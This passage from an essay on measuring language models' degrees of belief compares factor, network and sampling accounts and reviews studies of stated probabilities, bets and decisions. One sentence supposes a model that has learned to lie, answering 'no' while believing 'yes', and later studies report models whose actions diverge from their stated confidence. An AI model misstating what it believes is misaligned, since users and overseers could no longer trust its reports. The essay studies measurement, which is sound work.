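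$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

Here *as* is the total probability of all assenting replies, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and *ds* is the total for dissenting replies. If *as* is 0.60, *ds* is 0.20 and evasive replies have the rest, the credence is 0.75. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice.

Keeling and Street consider nearly the same formula and reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude expressions of certainty and doubt on purpose. A model should say "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and we can't check this if the phrase helped determine the credence. This is a good reason, but if a model answers "probably" almost every time, its credence is based on the few remaining replies.

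The formula also fixes the wording of the question, which makes it resemble an operationalist definition and gives it the same drawback. If "Is it true that *p*?" yields a different number, the definition gives no reason to regard the two numbers as estimates of one credence. Hofweber and colleagues are close to operationalists about the strength of belief, but they are realists about belief itself, since they first require internal states that aim at truth, which an operationalist would not.

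They acknowledge that their definition covers only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that has learned to lie. If a model answers "no" while believing "yes", the formula assigns the model a low credence. Calling the answer a lie would require a way to identify the belief apart from the answer, and they think it is unclear whether one exists.

Unlike Savage's credences, theirs need not obey the laws of probability. A model might have a credence of 0.6 that the Tagus is longer and 0.6 that it is not. They count this as irrational in a model that aims at truth, citing James Joyce's proof that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, some alternative credences are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Inaccuracy can be measured by the squared distance of each credence from the truth, where true propositions count as 1 and false ones as 0. Whichever river is longer, the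 two credences of 0.6 have a total inaccuracy of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while two credences of 0.5 have a total of 0.50.

### Two papers from 2026

Two recent papers handle these questions in opposite ways. Matta and colleagues imagine a probability distribution over all the ways the world might be, and define a model's credence in an answer as the total probability of the worlds in which that answer is correct. They call this credence latent and state that nobody can read it off the model's weights. However, they do not assume that the model has a hidden state of this kind, and they also call the credence a "normative reference object". They ask whether the model's answers could have come from any such distribution.

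One of their tests uses two-step questions. For example, "Where was the director of Fight Club born?" is harder than "Where was David Fincher born?" because it also requires knowing who directed the film. Confidence in the first answer should therefore never exceed confidence in the second. When they measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers, it was higher for the two-step version of 31% of the questions.

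Matta and colleagues explain that such a failure could lie in the model's beliefs or in the measurement. They would attribute it to the beliefs if the measure had passed separate tests, but it failed one of them, which requires confidence to stay the same when a question is reworded. They still describe the 31% as genuine incoherence in the model, which goes further than their own rule allows. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the more probable answers appear too often. With 16 samples, the standard error can be as high as 0.125, so chance alone will often put the two confidences in the wrong order when they are close.

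Matta and colleagues' approach is closest to Hood's view that a latent variable model is a hypothesis one can test without believing. However, a psychologist whose factor model fits poorly would normally look for a better model of the people who took the test. Matta and colleagues instead treat a poor fit as a fault in the language model or in the measure, because their standard describes how a rational believer ought to answer.

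In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Matthew Dixon studies the probabilities of a model's responses rather than its internals, and explicitly claims no access to its "true belief". His latent variable is a state of the world, such as whether a patient needs urgent care. Suppose one prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their probabilities add up to 0.60 for each prompt. Dixon then fits a correction using cases where he knows the right probability, which might change 0.60 to 0.51.

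This worked fairly well on artificial cases with known probabilities. Dixon tested two small OpenAI models on 24 cases, twice each, and counted how often the corrected estimate stayed within a preset margin when the presentation changed. With paraphrases, it did 93.8% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. When the evidence was moved before the definitions of the possible states, without changing either, the rates were 70.8% and 81.3%. When he replaced a piece of evidence with contradictory evidence in 12 cases, the estimates moved in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

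Dixon is an instrumentalist about the language model, which he uses much as a doctor uses a thermometer. But an instrumentalist in psychometrics still wants to summarize the test-taker's answers, while Dixon's correction removes whatever is peculiar to the model. If a model regularly overestimates how many patients are urgent, a good correction cancels that bias. Someone who wanted to know what the model believes would need to keep it.

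## Whether answers alone can tell the readings apart

A realist and a defender of a sampling model can accept the same table of correlations but still disagree about what produced it. If some pattern in the answers were possible under only one of their accounts, researchers could settle the dispute by collecting more answers. Psychometricians have found several patterns that count against a single common cause, but none that establishes that such a cause exists.

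### Equivalent models that are not equally plausible

Every network of yes-or-no variables has an equivalent latent variable model, as the Ising example showed, and the reverse also holds. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (van Bork et al., 2021) argues that this result is less troubling than it looks, because it concerns two large families of models. A researcher usually defends one simple member of a family, and its equivalent in the other family is often a model nobody would propose.

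A network can exactly reproduce the correlations among four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor. For continuous scores, the connection between two tests in such a network is their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after controlling for the other two.

| Pair of tests | Correlation | Connection in the equivalent network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
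| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

In this network every test affects every other. Each of the four tests has one number, and each of the six connections is the product of the numbers for the two tests it joins. A single common cause would explain that regularity. Someone who believes that the abilities influence one another has no obvious reason to expect it.

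Translating a network model into a latent variable model is just as awkward as the reverse. Network theorists simplify a model by removing connections. Van Bork and colleagues give an example with four observed variables and only four of the six possible connections. The equivalent latent variable model needs three latent variables, and its loadings must satisfy a complicated rule. It is hard to think of a psychological theory that would imply such a rule.

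They therefore compare the models that researchers actually defend, which are one-factor models and sparse networks, where some connections are missing. No one-factor model is also a sparse network. With one factor, the partial correlation between two indicators is never zero, has the same sign as the ordinary correlation and is no larger in absolute size. A sparse network can break all three rules.

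Suppose worrying affects depressed mood only through sleep problems. If worrying correlates 0.6 with sleep problems, and sleep problems correlate 0.5 with depressed mood, then worrying and depressed mood correlate 0.30, and their partial correlation controlling for sleep problems is zero. A one-factor model can match these correlations only if sleep problems have a loading of 1, because the square of that loading must equal 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.30. Sleep problems would then be the factor, so the factor would be observed, not latent.

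Van Bork and colleagues base a test on this difference. They count how many partial correlations in a data set reverse sign or exceed the ordinary correlation. Then they simulate 1,000 data sets from the best-fitting model of each kind and see which model makes the observed count more probable. With ten variables, the test correctly identified data from a one-factor model 80% to 90% of the time. It correctly identified data from a network 43% of the time with 200 people, 83% with 500 and 94% with 2,000.

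They applied it to 414 people's answers to nine questions about procrastination, which earlier studies had explained by a single factor. The observed count had a probability of 0.246 under the network and 0.020 under the one-factor model. Adding a second factor for the reverse-worded questions gave a similar result. But they warn that the better of two models may be entirely wrong.

The simulated networks contained both positive and negative connections, which makes reversals common. If every connection is positive, no partial correlation in the population reverses sign or exceeds the ordinary one, so the test must rely on chance reversals where a connection is missing. The test may therefore be weaker for symptoms that make one another worse, or abilities that help one another grow, the cases that first made network models attractive.

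### The tetrad test

A much older check on the one-factor model uses only the correlations. Four tests have six correlations, which form three pairs that each include all four tests. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, the product of each pair is the same:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23} = \lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$$

For the four tests above, the products 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024. Psychometricians call the difference between two of these products a tetrad difference, and say that the tetrads vanish when all the differences are zero.

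Real data can fail this check. If the third and fourth tests were both verbal and correlated 0.50 instead of 0.42, the first product would be 0.36 and the other two would still be 0.3024, which a single factor could not produce.

However, passing the test does not establish a common cause. In Thomson's sampling model, each test draws a random share of the mind's elements. Multiplying the square roots of two tests' shares gives their expected correlation, just as multiplying their loadings does in a one-factor model. Suppose the mind has 1,000 elements and the four tests draw shares of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. The square roots are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the expected correlations are exactly those in the table.

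In Thomson's model, the tetrads vanish even though no single attribute causes the scores. *Measuring mental capacity* calls Spearman's and Thomson's models "statistically indistinguishable", but researchers can also look at how the tests relate to other variables.

### A test that uses an outside variable

Psychologists often fit a one-factor model to a questionnaire, add up the answers, and study how the total relates to health or income. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, object that a good fit shows that one factor can account for the correlations between the answers, but not whether that factor or something specific to one question affects health.

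They call a factor model structural if the latent variable is the only link between the indicators and everything else. In that case, any outside variable *Z* must be independent of the indicators once the latent variable is held fixed. *Z* could be a treatment, a later illness or a person's sex. The average score on test *i* in a group is then a constant plus the loading times the group's average on the latent variable, so two groups differ by

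$$E(X_i \mid Z=z) - E(X_i \mid Z=z^*) = \lambda_i\,\big[E(\eta \mid Z=z) - E(\eta \mid Z=z^*)\big]$$

The bracket is the same for every test, so the differences between the groups must be proportional to the loadings. Researchers can check this without observing η. If a training course raises η by 0.5, scores on the four tests should rise by 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If the first three rise by these amounts and the fourth does not change, the course must have affected some of the tests other than through η.

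The rule holds even if *Z* correlates with the latent variable but has no causal connection with it. It also holds if the indicators affect one another, as long as the factor equation is correct and *Z* relates to the indicators only through the latent variable.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt apply the test to a popular life satisfaction questionnaire in which people rate five statements from 1 to 7. In a study of about 13,000 Americans, the most satisfied third were 26% less likely to die over the next four years than the least satisfied third. Taken individually, four of the statements were each associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was associated with a risk only 2% lower.

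The test statistic was 57.25, whereas a structural model would typically give about 4. This version relies on estimated loadings, which could be wrong if the errors on different statements are correlated. A second version needs no loadings but requires an outside variable with at least three values, so death and earlier physical activity were combined to form four groups. The statistic was then 141.73, compared with a typical value of about 8 if the model were structural.

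The gap between the fifth statement and the others is not trivial, although a statistical test with more than 10,000 people can reject a model over a trivial discrepancy. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt conclude that no single quantity called life satisfaction both underlies the five answers and accounts for their relation to mortality. They still think the questionnaire is useful. An instrumentalist should care about this result too, because a total that weights all five answers equally is a poor summary for predicting who will die.

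If a questionnaire passed this test with many treatments and outcomes, they would count that as evidence for a single causal variable, though not as proof. The evidence would be weaker than it seems, because Thomson's model can also pass. Suppose a course strengthens each of the 1,000 elements by 0.02. The first test draws 810 elements, so its total rises by 16.2. The standard deviation of that total is the square root of 810, about 28.5, so the gain is 0.57 standard deviations. The other three tests gain 0.51, 0.44 and 0.38. These gains are proportional to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, as they would be if the course had raised a single factor.

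If a narrower course strengthened only ten elements, by 2 each, the average gains would be the same, but the fourth test might happen to draw on just one of the ten and gain 0.11, or on six and gain 0.63. The test can therefore reveal a sampling model when the outside variable affects few elements, but probably won't when it affects many.

### New evidence in the prompt

Evidence is the obvious outside variable for a language model. A researcher can ask the question about the Tagus and the Ebro with and without a sentence that gives the rivers' lengths. If one credence underlies the answers, and the added sentence affects them only by changing that credence, the sentence should shift each prompt's answer in proportion to that prompt's slope.

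The comparison has to use logits because the slope multiplies the credence on that scale. The five prompts in the Tagus example had equal slopes, since the answers about the two pairs of rivers differed by about 2.3 logits with every prompt. If the new sentence raises the logit of the credence by 1, the probabilities should change as follows.

| Prompt | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
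| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the Tagus longer than the Ebro? | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Is it true that the Tagus is longer than the Ebro? | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Of the Tagus and the Ebro, is the Tagus the longer river? | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Does the Tagus exceed the Ebro in length? | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Would an atlas list the Tagus as longer than the Ebro? | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The probabilities rise by between 0.12 and 0.22, so someone comparing these increases directly might wrongly conclude that the evidence affected the prompts differently. A prompt with half the slope should move by 0.5 on the logit scale.

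If the fourth answer stayed at 0.55 while the others rose, a single credence could not fully explain the answers. But the difference might come only from the wording. A sentence containing the word "longer" could make "yes" more likely after prompts that repeat the word, whatever the sentence says about the rivers. A researcher could check this by adding a sentence that uses the same words about another pair of rivers. The fifth prompt has a different problem because, strictly, it asks about atlases. Evidence that atlases often get river lengths wrong should affect its answer differently from the others, and that difference would show only that the five prompts don't all express the same proposition.

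A related test uses the true answer as the outside variable. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) tests whether a language model's decision carries information about the outcome that its stated belief leaves out. If it does not, then among patients to whom a model gives the same probability of kidney disease, those it recommends for screening should be no more likely to have the disease than the others. Smolin and Wilder run a similar check but replace the stated belief with the credence they infer from all 16 answers.

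### Repeated trials without memory

Psychometricians devised the tetrad test and its successors for use on people. The way a language model works makes some of the remaining questions easier to answer and changes which rival accounts are credible. The following argument for this is original and has no published source.

A 0.70 probability of solving an item could describe John himself or only people at his level. To find out which, a researcher would have to give John the same item repeatedly and erase his memory of it between attempts. Borsboom and colleagues, borrowing from Lord and Novick's 1968 textbook, call this "intermediate brainwashing".

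The closest thing to such a test in people is a survey that asks the same question twice. The political scientist Gary King (2025) reported in a lecture that about 25% of people change their answer to a yes-or-no question when nothing relevant has happened in between. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* reports that the researchers put several unrelated questions between the two, and that none of the 9,472 respondents in one data set mentioned noticing the repetition.

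Two answers per person are too few to estimate anyone's probability of giving a particular answer. If everybody gave their usual answer 85% of the time, about a quarter would answer differently the second time. The same would happen if half the respondents always gave the same answer and the other half tossed a coin. A language model, however, can answer one prompt a thousand times, each time in a context that contains none of its earlier answers. If it says "yes" in 620 of the runs, its probability of saying "yes" is between about 0.59 and 0.65.

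Repetition also allows a stricter test of the claim that one credence lies behind the answers. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, an online notebook, tentatively suggests a geometric way to tell Thomson's model from a factor model. With more elements than tests, Thomson's model puts no geometric restriction on people's expected scores, whereas a factor model does, and with one factor they must all lie on a line. This is hard to check in psychology because the observed scores include noise. Repeating the questions to a language model in fresh contexts averages out most of that noise.

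If Smolin and Wilder's formula for yes-or-no decisions is correct, the logits for any two prompts, plotted against each other across many propositions, must lie on a straight line. They will correlate perfectly once there are enough runs to estimate them precisely. Suppose instead that the network contains many elements, that one prompt draws a random 81% of them and the other a random 64%, and that each logit depends on the sum of the elements drawn. The logits would then correlate at about 0.72, however many runs the researcher collected.

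This test needs repeated answers to each prompt about each proposition, and Smolin and Wilder's main data contain only one. A realist whose view failed the test could also reply that each prompt's answer depends on the credence plus a stable quirk, such as an association between "atlas" and "Tagus" that affects one prompt and one pair of rivers. The quirks would act as the errors in a factor model, and a sampling model could again match the correlations. So repeated answers can refute the claim that the answers depend on the credence alone, but they can't show whether the answers depend on a credence with quirks or on an overlapping set of elements.

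### Separate answers cannot form a network

Symptoms can cause one another because they occur in the same person, but answers from separate contexts have no such connection. If a researcher changed the first answer about the Tagus from "yes" to "no", the other four probabilities would stay the same, because none of those instances receives the first answer as input and the weights do not change between runs. An Ising model might still fit the five answers well, but its couplings could not represent effects of one answer on another.

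Psychologists have to argue about whether poor sleep causes low mood in people. For a language model, knowing how the system works is enough to establish, without any data, that one answer does not cause another when each prompt has its own separate context. If all five prompts come up in one conversation, the first answer is part of the text that produces the second, and a model that has just said "yes" may keep saying it. The contexts are also not separate if a product stores notes from one conversation for use in the next, or if the prompts follow a shared passage of reasoning. The features inside a language model could also form a network while it processes one prompt, but that is a claim about its internals, not its answers.

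Selection can also make answers correlate without a common cause, as in Kruis and Maris's example of discarded questionnaires. Smolin and Wilder keep a case only if all 16 of a model's answers are in a readable format. They kept nearly every case for most of the models, but only 63% for one model in one field. Discarding cases would distort the correlations only if unreadable answers were more common when the answers disagreed, which seems unlikely but is easy to check by looking at the discarded cases.

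### Common causes that are not credences

If the answers to different prompts rise and fall together across propositions, and neither mutual influence nor selection is responsible, the answers must have a common cause. We already know that all five prompts go to the same weights and mention the Tagus and the Ebro. The weights alone cannot explain why "yes" is more likely for this pair of rivers than for the second pair, because they are the same in both cases. But the weights and the rivers' names together could easily produce answers that vary together. A common cause is therefore almost guaranteed for a language model, so signs of one are poor evidence for a credence.

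A language model might have no information about rivers except how often their names appear in its training text. Asked whether one river is longer than another, it would be more likely to answer "yes" the more often the first name appears compared with the second. All its answers would depend on this single quantity, so the tetrads would vanish and, with enough runs, the logits for any two prompts would lie on a straight line. Yet the quantity measures fame, and nobody would call it a degree of belief about length.

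Giving this model evidence reveals the problem. A sentence stating the two lengths doesn't change how famous the rivers were in the training text, so the model's answers don't shift. The proportionality test alone would miss this, because five shifts of zero are proportional to any set of slopes. A researcher also has to check that the answers shift, and that they shift in the right direction.

Thomson's model is a more serious alternative. One prompt might draw mostly on features that represent numerical lengths, another on features that represent the contents of reference works, and all the prompts might share some features. A sentence giving the lengths of both rivers could change many of these features at once. Every answer would then move roughly in proportion to its slope, as the four test scores did when a course strengthened all 1,000 elements.

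To tell a set of separate features apart from a single credence, a researcher would need to change a few of the features and leave the rest alone. She can give the model narrower evidence, but she cannot tell from its answers how many features that evidence has changed. To find out, she would have to look at the model's activations or change some of them directly while it answers.

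## How well one latent credence predicts a language model's answers

A language model's answers could show that no single number accounts for its behaviour, but they can't by themselves show that it has a single credence in a proposition. Several researchers have found signs that one number is not enough, since language models state probabilities that don't add up and place bets that contradict their stated confidence. Smolin and Wilder got a result more favourable to a single credence when they tested whether a credence inferred from some of a model's answers predicts the others.

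### Sixteen questions about one patient

They tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three fields with 500 cases each. The first is screening for kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the proposition is that a particular player is one. In the third, the model reads about two versions of a social science survey experiment, and the proposition is that the average response was higher in the first version.

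Three of the 16 prompts ask about the probability itself. One asks for a number, one for a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the standard to the model, and the other 12 set it in one of three ways. A prompt may tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. It may state that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Or it may offer a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet gains an average of 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. All three prompts therefore call for the same decision from anyone who wants the best average result. Smolin and Wilder also wrote matching sets for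 thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Every prompt, including the one for a number, includes an instruction to reason before answering. Each prompt has its own context, so the model reasons separately for each of the 16 answers about a patient.

### Why the response curves must rise

In their formula, the latent credence *z* affects a yes-or-no decision only through α + β·logit(*z*), with an α and a β for each prompt. They impose this severe restriction because a single number could encode any behaviour if answers could depend on *z* in any way.

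One could write a model's 13 decisions about a patient as a string of ones and zeros and treat the string as the digits of a number between 0 and 1. A rule that looks up the corresponding digit for each prompt would then reproduce every decision. But the number would only be a record of the answers, so nobody would call it a degree of belief.

Smolin and Wilder exclude such rules by requiring every β to be positive, so that the model becomes more likely to recommend screening as *z* rises, whichever prompt it receives. A model that recommended screening when *z* was 0.2 or 0.6 but not when it was 0.4 would violate this requirement. The requirement comes from decision theory, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that it holds for a broad class of nearly rational decision makers, including those who choose partly at random, provided that screening is worth more when the patient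 is sick.

The formula also gives each prompt a decision threshold, the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the threshold is 0.20 and β is 2, the model recommends screening with probability 0.17 when *z* is 0.1 and 0.75 when *z* is 0.3. If β is 10 instead, these probabilities are nearly 0 and 1, so the model effectively applies a cut-off.

### Predicting the answers held back

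Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from most of the cases and kept about 100 in each field for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the probability answers.

The predictions were scored in two ways. The concordance index takes pairs of cases that the model answered differently, such as one patient it would screen and one it wouldn't, and gives the proportion of pairs in which the prediction was higher for the patient it would screen. Guessing gives 0.5. *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the predictions explain. For highly capable models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95 and *R*² roughly 60% to 90%. Weaker models scored much lower, and predictability broadly followed the models' ranking on a public index of capability.

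An *R*² this high is impressive for yes-or-no answers. If a model recommended screening with probability 0.9 for half the patients and 0.1 for the other half, predicting its answers from these exact probabilities would give an *R*² of only 64%, because the rest of the variation is chance. The best models must therefore recommend screening with probability close to 0 or 1 for most patients. The fitted curves are consistent with this, since the probability of "yes" rises slowly and unevenly with *z* in weak models and comes closer to a sharp step in strong ones.

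Smolin and Wilder also tried two models that were more flexible. One let the curves bend, as long as they kept rising. The other gave each case a second latent variable, in case the answers reflected two quantities, such as how likely the disease is and how cautious the language model is about that patient. In all 27 combinations of language model and field, the predictions were almost the same as before.

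This is good evidence that one number is enough for prediction, but it doesn't favour a single credence over Thomson's overlapping elements, which can also produce answers that one number summarizes well.

### Unfamiliar framings and fields

A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of prompt that played no part in the fitting. Smolin and Wilder used a version of the formula in which all the prompts share the same two constants and differ only in the instructed threshold τ:

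$$\text{logit}\,P(a_j=1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

Smolin and Wilder then fit the constants on prompts about thresholds and costs and predicted how a model would respond to bets. They also fit them on kidney disease and Werewolf and predicted decisions about survey experiments. In other tests, they changed both the framing and the field. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and *R*² was about 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were clearly worse than when the fitting had included the same kind of prompt. *R*² also fell when they inferred *z* only from the probability answers and Werewolf was the new field.

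The transfer strengthens the realist argument that successful prediction would be a coincidence if the latent variable were only a summary. A bet and a screening rule look different, so if the model's answers came from unrelated habits, there would be no reason to expect the same formula to fit both. But the model reasons before it decides, so it could simply write down an estimate such as "about 12%" and compare it with whatever threshold the prompt implies. Its answers would then fit the formula even if it worked out the estimate afresh each time.

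### The stated probability as a measurement

In practice, 16 prompts may be unnecessary. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on all the other answers with predictions based only on the probability the model stated when asked for one. They measured how far the concordance of each rose above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if the full set reached 0.92 and the stated probability alone reached 0.89, the stated probability would recover 0.39/0.42, or 93%, of the full set's gain over chance. The stated probability recovered over 90% in the best models and considerably less in weak ones.

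The stated probability also fixes the scale of *z*, which affects what one can conclude about decisions. Suppose a prompt tells a language model to screen at a 20% probability of disease, but its fitted threshold is 10%. The model may be applying the rule too loosely, or its credence may be 20% when it states 10%. Anchoring *z* to the stated probability attributes the whole discrepancy to the decision, but the data don't support that explanation over the other.

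Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, face the same ambiguity when they infer a model's preferences from its medical decisions, using its stated probability as a proxy for its belief. Suppose a model must choose between two diagnoses and switches to "ill" when its stated probability of illness reaches 10%. It apparently treats a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If its credence at that point is really 20%, the ratio is only four. They report that asking for the probability in other ways did not change their results significantly. This suggests that the wording matters little, but all the stated probabilities could still share an error.

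Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about probabilities or costs. If the two thresholds were 0.30 and 0.15, rescaling *z* would change both numbers but could not make them equal, so such a model would be treating equivalent instructions differently. This is compatible with a single credence, since each prompt may have its own threshold. Smolin and Wilder mention that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet. In the strongest model they examined for differences between framings, the differences had largely disappeared.

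They conclude that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, though these need not be probabilities. A model might say that an event has a 60% chance and then refuse a bet that is favourable at that probability, even though both answers rise and fall with the same quantity.

### Differences between patients

Concordance and *R*² both compare one case with another. *R*² measures success against each prompt's average answer, so a prediction improves the score only by identifying which patients the model is more inclined to screen. Much of that success could come from differences between the patients. Each prompt contains the patient's age, blood pressure history and other details, and anything in the network that responds sensibly to those details will rank an 80-year-old with diabetes above a healthy 25-year-old.

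Suppose a network had two separate ways of estimating a patient's risk, one for stating probabilities and one for making decisions. Each estimate equals the risk the patient's profile suggests plus its own error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale. If the suggested risk varies among patients with a standard deviation of 1.5, the two estimates correlate 0.90, and one latent variable would appear to explain both. Among patients with very similar profiles, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation would be 0.26. A high correlation in a varied sample therefore doesn't rule out separate estimates. Determining whether there are one or two would require many cases that look equally risky, or differences among answers about the same case.

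In their last experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about 30 cases in each field, without asking for a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers about a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This would happen if, for example, the average answers after different pieces had a standard deviation of 0.10 and repeated answers after the same piece did too.

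For each case, they then gave the models all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Probability answers and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. They still predicted each other somewhat when they followed different pieces, which suggests that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs.

Differences between patients can't explain why predictions are better within a piece of reasoning, since the patient is the same either way. However, the reasoning text is a common cause of the answers, and anyone can read it. If it describes a patient as low-risk, later answers may agree just because each depends on that sentence. The experiment gives a good reason to attribute credences to instances as well as to models, but it doesn't show that the instances share anything beyond the weights, the case and the text.

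### Bets against stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a much less favourable conclusion with seven somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and recorded each model's confidence. In a separate prompt, they gave the model a market probability and $100 and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a higher probability than the market price implies should bet on it. No model bet in line with its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. All but one of the models always chose the right side in a practice round with a fair coin, so most could handle the task itself.

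Pal and colleagues sometimes told the models to maximize expected money and sometimes to use a rule that favours smaller bets. A model chose the same side under both instructions about 90% of the time. Something stable other than the models' expressed confidence was guiding the bets.

A distorted scale could account for some of this. Suppose a model states 40% when its credence is 55%, and the market probability is 45%. If the model acts on its credence, it will bet on the event, even though its stated number implies a bet against it. The market probability was also new information, but that can't explain opposite bets, because someone who moves partway from 55% towards 45% still gives the event a higher probability than the market's.

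Distortion is a less plausible explanation for any mismatch in Pal and colleagues' other two experiments, which depend only on the order of a model's confidences. In one, the model could either answer a trivia question or call a search tool. They sorted 400 questions into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the model searched less often as confidence rose. The rank correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and a few were close to zero, including one for Llama 3.1 8B with confidence taken from its token probabilities.

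In the other experiment, they told the model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it gave way. A perfectly consistent model, which gives way more often the less confident it is, would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama scored only 0.04 when they measured confidence by token probabilities, but 0.59 when they used the agreement among 100 sampled answers. So at least part of Llama's low score came from a poor indicator of confidence, much as one bad item can make a test look unreliable.

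Pal and colleagues find it plausible both that their measures of confidence were flawed and that the models have no fixed internal confidence. The low rank correlations count against a single credence that governs every response, at least in some of these models. These correlations are harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's results than the bets are, though the tasks also differ. Searching and giving way to a user depend on habits from training, such as politeness, which may vary from question to question.

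*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a milder failure. The models' stated confidence was informative about their accuracy, but they mostly kept answering even when they were told that mistakes carried heavy penalties. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, this would be a misplaced threshold for answering, which is not evidence against a shared credence.

### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

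*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a model's decision reveals anything about who is ill that its stated probability does not. The tasks concern heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young children. The models tested were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They were asked about 200 cases per task, five times each, and could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

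All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% on average for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for the other models. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the remaining dependence between decision and illness, so miscalibration alone does not explain the failure.

A model's decisions can add information to its stated probability even if a single credence explains both, because the stated number may be an imprecise report of that credence. Suppose a model states a 20% probability of illness for every patient in a group, when its credence is 10% for half of them and 30% for the rest, and it diagnoses illness only in the second half. If its credences are accurate, 30% of the patients it diagnoses are ill, compared with 10% of the others.

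When Smolin and Wilder repeated the check with the inferred *z* instead of the stated number, the remaining dependence was below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. This supports the explanation, but they inferred *z* partly from the decision they were checking, which makes the check a little easier to pass.

The requirement that choices move with stated belief fared better. The confidence interval was entirely on the predicted side of zero in nine of the 16 combinations, included zero in six, and was entirely on the opposite side in one, Llama on fever.

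### Probabilities that do not add up

The oldest complaint is that models violate the laws of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models for probabilities of related events and combined them in ways that should give zero, such as the probability of rain with wind, plus that of rain without wind, minus that of rain. The models' results deviated systematically from zero, in much the same way as people's do.

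Zhu and Griffiths explain this by analogy with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment in which a person imagines a few instances of an event and pulls the resulting estimate towards the middle of the scale. Suppose the two kinds of rain each have a probability of 0.30, so that rain has a probability of 0.60, and the model's answer is 0.1 plus 0.8 times each probability. Its answers are then 0.34 for each kind and 0.58 for rain. The answers for the two kinds add up to 0.68, which is 0.10 more than the answer for rain, although the underlying credences are coherent. The theory also fits the finding that repeated judgments vary most when their average is in the middle of the scale. With ten imagined instances, the variance of the observed proportion is 0.025 for an event with probability 0.5 and 0.009 for one with probability 0.1. On this account, a noisy, compressed report of a latent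 probability can be expected to produce incoherent answers.

Newer results are harder to explain by compression. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether the answers of seven frontier models satisfy the law of total probability. Under this law, if a quarter of patients have diabetes, and the risk of kidney disease is 40% with diabetes and 10% without it, the overall risk must be 17.5%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and the persistent failures occurred on particular questions. A uniform distortion would affect similar questions alike, so these failures must have another cause.

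Even so, the law connects credences in different propositions. Smolin and Wilder estimate a separate *z* for each proposition and don't constrain how the *z*s relate to one another, so a model could satisfy their formula and break every law of this kind. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* includes a test of the same sort, and models that did well on its decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

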